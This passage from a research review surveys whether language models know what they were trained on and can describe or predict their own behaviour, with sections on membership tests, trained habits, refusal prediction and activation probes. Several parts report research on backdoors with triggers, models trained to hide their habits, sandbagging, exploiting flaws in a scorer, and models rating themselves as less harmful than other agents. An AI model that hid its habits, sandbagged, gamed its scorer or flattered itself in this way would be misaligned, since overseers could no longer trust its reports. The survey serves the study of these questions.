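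Averaging over many pairs makes the difference much easier to detect. The mean difference within pairs was 0.71 times its standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about ((1.645 + 0.842)/0.71)² = 12.3 pairs, or 13 in practice. Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%.

The table shows how much the result depends on the reference model. AUROC measures how well the test separates inserted documents from held-out ones.

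| Reference model | AUROC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss only) | 0.519 | Not given |
| OLMo 2 1B before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same training data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

The loss alone is nearly useless for telling which documents a model has read when the documents are equally difficult. Even the best test without a reference model reached only 0.566. A model that judged whether it had read a text by how predictable the text seemed would have the same problem, because it would mostly detect easy texts.

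It would also wrongly identify a document as one the model had read when only the field was familiar. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted became more probable too, because the model had read other papers like them. This gain averaged 0.0421 per token, more than the additional 0.0232 for inserted papers. Banaei and colleagues also compared sets of 13 papers that the model had never read with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had read the papers.

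Repetition makes a single document easier to detect. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test caught 6% of inserted papers that appeared once and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although the higher figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Later training makes documents harder to detect, and those from roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Post-training weakened the effect much less, with 89% of the average effect remaining afterwards.

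### Copies and fame

Web data contain many copies of popular texts. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) took 747 sentences from the middle of six classic novels and counted how often each appeared in the public pre-training data of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. He compared the loss of an OLMo-2 model on each sentence with that of a similar-sized Pythia model. If exposure leaves a trace, the model whose training data contained more copies of a sentence should have the lower loss on it.

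This comparison cancels most of the differences between easy and hard sentences. One model family might still have a lower loss on a whole novel for other reasons, so Nik Khah compared sentences only within the same book. The correlation between extra copies and loss was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion parameters. For the larger pair it was −0.065, which chance could explain. Extra copies therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

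A loss test on one OLMo-2 model did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. But it did well on twelve famous lines with a median of 1,192 copies, distinguishing them from altered versions with an AUROC of 0.83. Famous lines are common in both datasets, though, so nobody can separate the effect of reading them often from whatever else makes them easy to predict. The count also doesn't show whether a line came from copies of the book or from people quoting it.

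The two studies seem to disagree, since eight copies were enough to detect most papers in the OLMo experiment, while hundreds of copies left almost no trace in the experiment with novels. However, the papers were much longer than the 10-to-16-word sentences, and the model read them in the last stage of its pre-training. Banaei and colleagues could also compare their model with one that differed only slightly from it, while Nik Khah had to compare two families of models trained on different data.

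Nik Khah also found that a common way of making "unseen" sentences, changing one word in a sentence from the training data, can give misleading results. The models preferred the original in more than 90% of pairs, but by about the same margin whether it had appeared in training once or a hundred times. They were apparently responding to the original author's better choice of word.

### Reciting a text without having read it

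A model can recite a passage word for word even when that passage was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them.

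Most of these passages had survived in slightly different copies. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Most of those were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed an original passage by itself.

They also produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning models on up to 2,000 copies of a post, with about half of the tokens in each copy replaced by random ones. Even a Qwen-2.5 model with half a billion parameters could then complete the original word for word. If that model denied having read the post, it would be right that it had not seen the exact text, but the post's author could reasonably object that the training copies were made from it.

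A model can also fail to recite something it has read. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports cases in which an outside test scored 0.97 at identifying training texts even though the model could reproduce none of them. The same study found that this kind of test, called membership inference, fails for the average text once the training data are large enough relative to the model.

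### Whether a model could know what outsiders cannot detect

These results suggest an argument against relying on a model's reports about what it has read. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the same prompt and compute whatever the model computes. So if outsiders with the weights cannot detect that a document was in the training data, the model cannot reliably report it either.

The argument is valid, but the tests so far don't establish its premise. Outsiders can also question the model, so establishing the premise would require ruling out every useful question as well as every statistical test. Banaei and colleagues used only token probabilities. They did not question the model or examine its internal activations or gradients (the changes to the weights that further training on a text would cause).

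Activations can contain information about training that these probabilities don't show. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random string. The model learned about one group of people first, then another. The researchers then trained it to say which group a name belonged to. It was right for 79.8% of the names it had not practised on, while guessing would get 50%.

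The model's reports probably reflected more than its confidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to separate the two groups. Matching the groups on measures of the model's confidence had little effect on the probes' performance at most points in the text. An outside test based on the model's loss would probably have missed much of the information the probes used.

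The trace was much weaker for individual training examples. In another version, the model learned about every person in both stages but saw different questions in each. Probes identified the stage in which it had seen a particular question only about 60% of the time, and further training on mixed data removed even this weak signal, while the probes for people still reached about 60% after such training. This fits the finding that 13 pairs of documents can reveal more than a single document. A model might be able to learn to report that it had read a lot by some author, yet still be unable to tell whether it had read a given article.

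None of this gives the model an advantage over outsiders. The probes use the same activations, and the model could report the groups only after the researchers had trained it on labelled examples. Outsiders also have one advantage, because they can compare the model with a twin, which the model can't do in an ordinary conversation.

### Asking the model directly

The obvious test is to show a model a text, ask whether the model has read it, and check the answer against the training data. A limited search found no study that did this, so there is no error rate to report. The closest result is the 79.8% from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but their model's training data already included both groups of names, and the model was specially trained to answer the question.

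Asking about well-known books would prove little. A model that claims to have read *Moby-Dick* is very likely right, but it could infer this from the novel being old, famous and free to copy, without any memory of reading it. The matched pairs from the OLMo experiment would make a fairer test, since only a coin flip decided which document in each pair the model read. Banaei and colleagues also post-trained their model, so one version can answer questions. If it claimed to have read 60% of the inserted documents and 60% of their partners, its answers would carry no information about what it had read.

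## Whether a model can describe what training taught it to do

Training gives a model habits as well as facts, often without describing those habits. To test whether a model can describe one, a researcher can train it on examples that show the habit but never name it, then ask the model to describe itself. The researcher knows the right answer, and the model can't have copied it from a description in those examples or the prompt. The researcher can also train a second copy on the opposite habit to check whether the model is only repeating general claims about language models, since both copies had the same claims in their earlier training data.

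Betley and co-authors used this design in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They called the ability to describe such habits behavioural self-awareness.

### A taste for risk

Their simplest task trained models to like or dislike risk. *Interim Research Report*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum by researchers who repeated the work, describes a training set of 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a risky option and a safe one. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50% chance of a large reward versus a smaller, guaranteed one. One copy of the model learned to always take the risk, and another learned to always avoid it. The training questions didn't label either option as risky or safe, and none was about the model itself.

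*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Betley and co-authors asked the risk-taking model to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". The cautious copy is the main control, because both copies would have called themselves risk-seeking if the wording of the question had suggested the answer.

Others have repeated the task with mixed results. Cocola (2025) trained the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and collected 100 one-word answers from each copy. After training on one set of questions, the risk-taking copy most often called itself "bold", but after training on another set, made up of lotteries, the most common word was "optimistic" regardless of which preference the model had been taught. Tests on new choices confirmed that the models had learned their preferences from both sets, so a model can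 acquire a habit without being able to name it.

Habits that depend on a trigger are harder still for a model to describe. Betley and co-authors also trained models to take risks only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and these models could report that they had this kind of backdoor. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, could not reproduce this with Gemma 3 12B. Their model responded to the trigger almost perfectly, but it did worse than the same model without this training on questions about whether it had a trigger.

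### How small a change is enough

These experiments mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, the adapted layer computes (*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*)*x*, where *α* is a fixed scaling factor and the rank *r* sets the size of the trained matrices *A* and *B*. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,000. At rank 1, *Ax* is a single number, so the adapter can only shift the layer's output along one direction, *B*, by an amount that depends on the input.

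A steering vector is even simpler, because it adds the same direction to the activations for every input. Wang and colleagues found that their much larger adapters behaved almost like steering vectors. They recorded what an adapter added to the network at 40 positions, half of them in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along one line. When the researchers trained a single vector instead of an adapter, the model made the same choices and described itself the same way.

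Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to two other habits that Betley and co-authors had studied. In one, a model learns to write code with security holes. In the other, a word game called Make Me Say, it learns to steer a conversation until the other person says a secret word, such as "ring". The table gives the share of answers that correctly described each habit. The models were Gemma 2 9B for risk, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B for code and Gemma 2 27B for the word game.

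| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| One vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

They give no scores for untrained models or for models with the opposite habit. But when they applied the risk vectors to the code questions, and the code vectors to the risk questions, only 10% to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. The vectors for the two habits also pointed in unrelated directions, so the training doesn't seem to activate a general ability in the model to describe itself.

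### A report or a likelier word

A vector could make a model call itself cautious just by making the word "cautious" more likely. To check for this, Wang and colleagues passed their "safe" vector through the matrix that turns the network's final activations into token scores. The ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "cautions" and words for "reduce" or "less" in several languages, as well as "clarinet". Words about risk also scored highly for risk vectors from many layers.

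But the vector also changes which option the model picks, and the model can pick an option without saying "cautious". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of caution, which many of its processes use. Training finds a direction that activates this representation, which changes both the model's choices and its description of itself. On this account, the description isn't based on the choices.

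The same mechanism works for subjects other than the model itself. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on the distances between known cities and a place called something like "City 12345", and a single vector was enough for the model to name the real city. The ability to name something the examples never named is evidently not limited to self-knowledge. One could test the risk vector by asking the model to describe somebody else. If it also called a typical investor bold, we would learn little from its description of itself.

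*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* says that the risk result requires privileged access to the model's own internals. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that the vector result may share a mechanism with other kinds of introspection. The first claim seems too strong for the risk task, because anyone who read the 288 examples could also tell that the model had learned to take risks.

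Plunkett and co-authors, whose work *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* summarises, provide better evidence against the likelier-word explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for several attributes, as a flat-hunter might weigh rent against distance from work. The models then reported these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Making one concept more prominent wouldn't be enough for a model to report several random weights correctly.

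### When the habit changes back

A self-description should also change if later training removes the habit. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse this effect. At each stage they measured harmful behaviour on 320 prompts and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful.

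Self-ratings rose and fell with behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. The match was worst for the trivia models after corrective training. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average harmfulness had risen to 0.71, and the corrective training lowered it only to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Someone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the problem was nearly fixed. The largest model had mostly recovered, so the two smaller ones must still have averaged about 0.55 for harmfulness.

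The rise has another possible explanation. A model trained to answer questions wrongly may call itself harmful because that seems like the wrong answer. This would fit the fact that the trivia models gave themselves higher ratings than the code models did, although the trivia models also behaved worse. Asking each model a few questions about itself that have neutral correct answers, such as who made it, would help to separate the two explanations.

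### Predicting one's own answers

To find self-knowledge that an observer couldn't get from the training examples, researchers can compare a model with another model trained on the same examples. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward* by asking models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. A typical question gave the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of what the model would write next. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". Other questions asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

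Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model to predict its own behaviour, using 30,000 examples, and tested it on kinds of prompts it had not been trained on. Before this training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. A different model was also trained on the same examples to predict the first model's behaviour. After training, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama 3.1 70B predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage can't be due to one model being better at prediction overall. More data didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

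The trained models could also predict roughly how likely each of their answers was. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" 70% of the time, so a calibrated model would give "a" a probability of 70%. In one test, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o, also trained on Llama's behaviour, had an error of 21.3 in predicting Llama. The training data contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama probably didn't learn these probabilities from it.

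In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old answers.

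The advantage disappeared outside simple tasks:

- GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than other models did.
- The models could not beat the most common answer when asked about long outputs, such as the name of a main character in a story they would write.
- Llama predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.
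- The training brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, internally computing that they would write "Fuji" and then extracting the second letter. That would explain the failures on long outputs, because a network can't compute a whole story internally before producing its first token. If so, the advantage also has limited use, because anyone with access to the model can send it the prompt and read the second letter instead of relying on a prediction that is right half the time.

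### What is true of one model and what is true of most

Developers would like to use models' self-descriptions for situations that they can't easily test, such as whether an agent would lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's account of its behaviour is really about that model. They used nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, lying, cheating on tasks and similar behaviour, and nine underlying models, three of which they also ran in a reasoning mode.

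They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed a given behavior in each. In the test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), each condition was a school or university subject, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict its rates and scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 0 because it predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject.

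A high correlation wouldn't be enough to show self-knowledge. If every assistant gives in more often on law than on arithmetic, a model could predict its own behaviour just by knowing what assistants are like. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the behaviour of the model under test.

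| Source of the prediction | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
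| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody is asked | 0.53 |

More information improved the models' predictions, but they had no clear advantage in predicting their own behaviour. A model's answers matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). When a model was given its own past results, it still made worse predictions than Claude Sonnet 4, which acted as an outside analyst with the same records (0.19 against 0.28).

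These comparisons would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the individual share of each behaviour as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 in the test of which academic subjects models find hard, meaning *r* was about 98% of *c*. It reached about 0.97 in tests of whether agents break the policies they work under.

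On the two evaluations of such policies, models predicted themselves better than they predicted AI agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21), so this is poor evidence of self-knowledge. The models also saw only the opening of each agent task, and long interactions are hard to forecast.

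Blandfort and Pawar found one small sign that a model's predictions reflect its own behaviour in particular. After they adjusted for how other models behave, predictions made from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. They point out that careful reading of the questions could produce this correlation without any self-knowledge.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that its answers became more flattering. Models given only a description of the situation predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points for models given the exact questions. The newer and larger models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the data don't rule out a modest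 improvement.

*The Quine Test* (2026) also finds no detectable advantage for self-written descriptions when the writers have the same information and prompts. When these differed, a model's descriptions of itself guided its choices better than descriptions another model wrote from the first model's recorded choices (0.904 against 0.771 on a measure of fidelity).

### Whether training can supply what is missing

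Blandfort and Pawar tried to train self-knowledge into four models by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. One set of records covered how often a model answers "yes" to different kinds of question. On kinds of question the models had not been trained on, the correlation between predicted and actual tendencies rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

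The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, so a model can end up describing how it behaved before the training. Qwen 2.5 72B's predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, but its predictions matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). Blandfort and Pawar report these figures but still say that Llama partly describes the model it used to be.

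Fine-tuning can make a model better at predicting its own behaviour, but it can also make that behaviour easier to predict. On the demographic bias test, Gemma's self-report improved by 0.41. But the average of other models' behaviour also predicted Gemma's better, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more like them. Only the remaining 0.29 could be self-knowledge. This gain was also narrow, and no version of the training improved predictions across all the evaluations.

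The researchers then repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 questions about single answers. The table compares how this training affected answers to those questions with how it affected descriptions of general tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy on its own single answers | Correlation for its general tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
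| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting what they would say next, but hardly any better at describing how they usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its next answer, and training only has to connect this information to the report. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't represented anywhere in the network at a single moment, so the model would have to run through many situations and count, or memorise the result.

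If that is right, it may also explain why the risk-taking models could describe themselves. Their training pushed every choice in the same direction, so the habit would have been present in the activations whenever they answered a question. A tendency to give way on law but not on chemistry would not produce such a constant signal. This is a guess, because nobody in these studies looked for the rates inside the network.

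### Predicting refusals

Refusals are a promising case for self-prediction, because safety training deliberately shapes them and they are usually clear from the first few words. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The models predicted whether they would refuse each request, then received the same request in a new conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how the model responded.

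| Model | All requests | Nearly always answered | Usually answered | Usually refused | Nearly always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

Llama's low score comes largely from predicting that it would refuse requests that it then answered. Gondil separates this bias from sensitivity, *d′*, which is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of refused requests that the model predicted it would refuse, the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it predicted it would refuse, and *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A model with 95% hits and 5% false alarms would have a *d′* of about 3.29. Llama also scored 3.29, slightly above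 Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, so despite the bias, its predictions were good at distinguishing the requests it would refuse from those it would answer.

The overall scores look less impressive when compared with a simple rule. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm. Models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests at level 3 and 57% of those at level 4. Level 4 requests made up a sixth of the set. If the models answered everything below level 3 and refused everything at level 5, someone who predicted refusal only for levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing anything about the particular model.

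Requests that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses are a better test. With three wordings of each request, the model must have given its less common response to just one wording in most of these cases, so always predicting the usual response would score about 67%. On requests it usually answered, GPT-5.2 did no better than this, but both Claude models scored higher. Gondil didn't test whether other models could make the same predictions, so even the Claude results may reflect a good sense of what assistants in general refuse, rather than a model's knowledge of itself.

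Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. An assistant often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. Gondil counted these replies as refusals, but when he counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. Only some models' confidence ratings were useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those, while 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came with the highest rating.

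### Adapters that make a model describe its habits

Researchers can train one small add-on that makes many models describe their own behaviour, instead of teaching each model separately. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. One version mentioned tidal pools in any context, and another played down fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across these versions to make whichever one it was attached to describe its own habit. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

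They tested the adapter in April 2026 on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits, such as subtly promoting one country's interests. The models had been trained not to confess these habits. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. By itself, the adapter described the habit correctly at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models.

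The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. One had learned dozens of ways to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model described 16 of 52 such habits, compared with only two without it. But it never stated their shared aim, which was to get high scores.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out knowledge that the models already have. As evidence, they report that a rank-1 adapter in one layer of Qwen3 14B achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, even though an adapter that small has little room to store descriptions of habits. Larger models also benefited more. With an adapter, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters described new habits correctly 37.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, all sizes stayed below 10%.

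The information must be somewhere in the fine-tuned model, but that doesn't mean the model could use it before the adapter was attached. The adapter was itself trained on hundreds of labelled examples, and it resembles an outside tool that extracts information from the network and reports it through the network's own output. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that it produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. Testing that would require comparing the model with another model trained on the same habits.

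The adapter also does less well with habits the model already had before the adapter was trained. When the researchers added a hidden habit to a model after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the habit was already present in the model on which they trained the adapter, the model described it in 8% to 10% of answers. The second case applies to a developer who wants to know about the ordinary habits of a deployed assistant, because the assistant already has those habits when the developer trains the adapter.

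False reports are the main practical problem. When a model has none of the habits the adapter was trained to describe, the adapter often reports one of them anyway. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, a habit called sandbagging. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from these models, but also in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that don't sandbag. If one in ten models sandbagged, a single such answer would raise the probability that the model sandbags from 10% to only about 19%.

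## Evidence from inside the network

Shenoy and colleagues' adapters made models describe habits they rarely described otherwise. A network can evidently contain information about itself that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers can look for this information in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

Even if a network contains information that a fact is missing, that information might not affect what the model does. Or it might affect the model's behavior, for instance by making it refuse to answer, while the model still gives a wrong answer when asked whether it knows the fact. OLMo2-1B's verb tenses implied one year while it stated another, so a model can use information in its grammar that it doesn't report.

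### How researchers read and change activations

For each token, a language model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, **w**·**x** + *b*, where **x** is the vector, **w** the weights and *b* a constant. Researchers train **w** and *b* on labelled examples so that the sum tends to be positive for, say, questions the model answers correctly and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new questions, the information is present in **x**, though the model may not use it.

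A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a large dictionary of directions:

**x** ≈ **b** + *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a direction and each *a* is the amount of it. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of directions in use, so only a few are active on any one token. Many of them match something a person can name, though the name is the researcher's guess, based on the texts where the direction is active.

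Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by intervening on it and observing the effect. They can add the direction to the activations (**x** + *α***d**), which they call steering, or alter the weights so that no layer can write along it. As a control, they add random directions of the same strength. Strong steering can put the network into a state that ordinary text would never produce, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

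### A direction for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the remaining names.

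For each direction, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of known and unknown names that activated it. They kept the directions that best separated the two groups across all four subjects. The top "unknown" direction in the 2B model was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name directions were also active more often on 283 song titles released after the models' cutoff.

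The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but the directions they found also affected the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, it refused nearly all of them. When they removed that direction from the weights, refusals fell sharply. Steering could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, or invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vectors were about twice as large as the activations they were added to.

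The direction also affects recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of the model's heads copy facts from a name to the place where the answer will appear. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

So the model has this information and uses it, but the evidence that it can report it is much weaker. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B yes-or-no questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the directions moved its answers the expected way, but only slightly, even though it could bring refusals to nearly 100%.

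### A familiar name with a missing fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. They built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, made of 30 million features. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt and checked the result by changing the features in the real model.

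When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names make these features more active. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-name features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport apparently at random.

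On this account, the model refuses by default, and recognizing a name removes that refusal. But the model can recognize a name even when it lacks the requested fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who was on the study's team, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse.

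This fits Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account of the feeling of knowing in people, in which familiarity comes first. Once the familiar name had stopped the language model from refusing, it gave a plausible guess, and its wording did not show that it was guessing.

The Karpathy case is a single example, though, and the features were less active for him than for Jordan. The network may therefore have contained a sign of the gap that was too weak to restore the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, so they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

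### Predicting a correct answer before the model gives it

Recognizing a name would not help a model judge which facts it can recall about someone it only partly knows, and such partial knowledge is common. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on 3,669 names and found that for 1,865 of them it could recall some facts but not others. They therefore trained probes on individual facts, using the activations at the last token before the answer.

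| Model | Probe accuracy | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82.0% | 50.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.9% | 56.4% | 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 79.4% | 67.4% | 0.85 |
| Pythia 70M | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.55 |

The probe for the smallest Pythia model was as accurate as the others only because about 82% of its facts had the same label, so always choosing that label would have scored just as well. Its AUROC shows that it could barely tell the labels apart.

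The labels make the task easier than predicting correct answers. Tamoyan and colleagues labelled a fact "known" if most of the relevant tokens in the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely next tokens, and "forgotten" if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. They left out cases that met neither condition. A model could rank the right word 400th and give a different answer, and the fact would still be labelled "known".

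In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. The probes used activations from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded after the question but before the first word of the reply. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own stated confidence.

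The models seem to have information that they fail to report. The comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples of the model's successes and failures but gave the model no such training before asking for its confidence. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their models in a similar way to estimate P(IK), the estimates became useful. Training may therefore be able to partly close the gap.

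### Errors that look like knowledge

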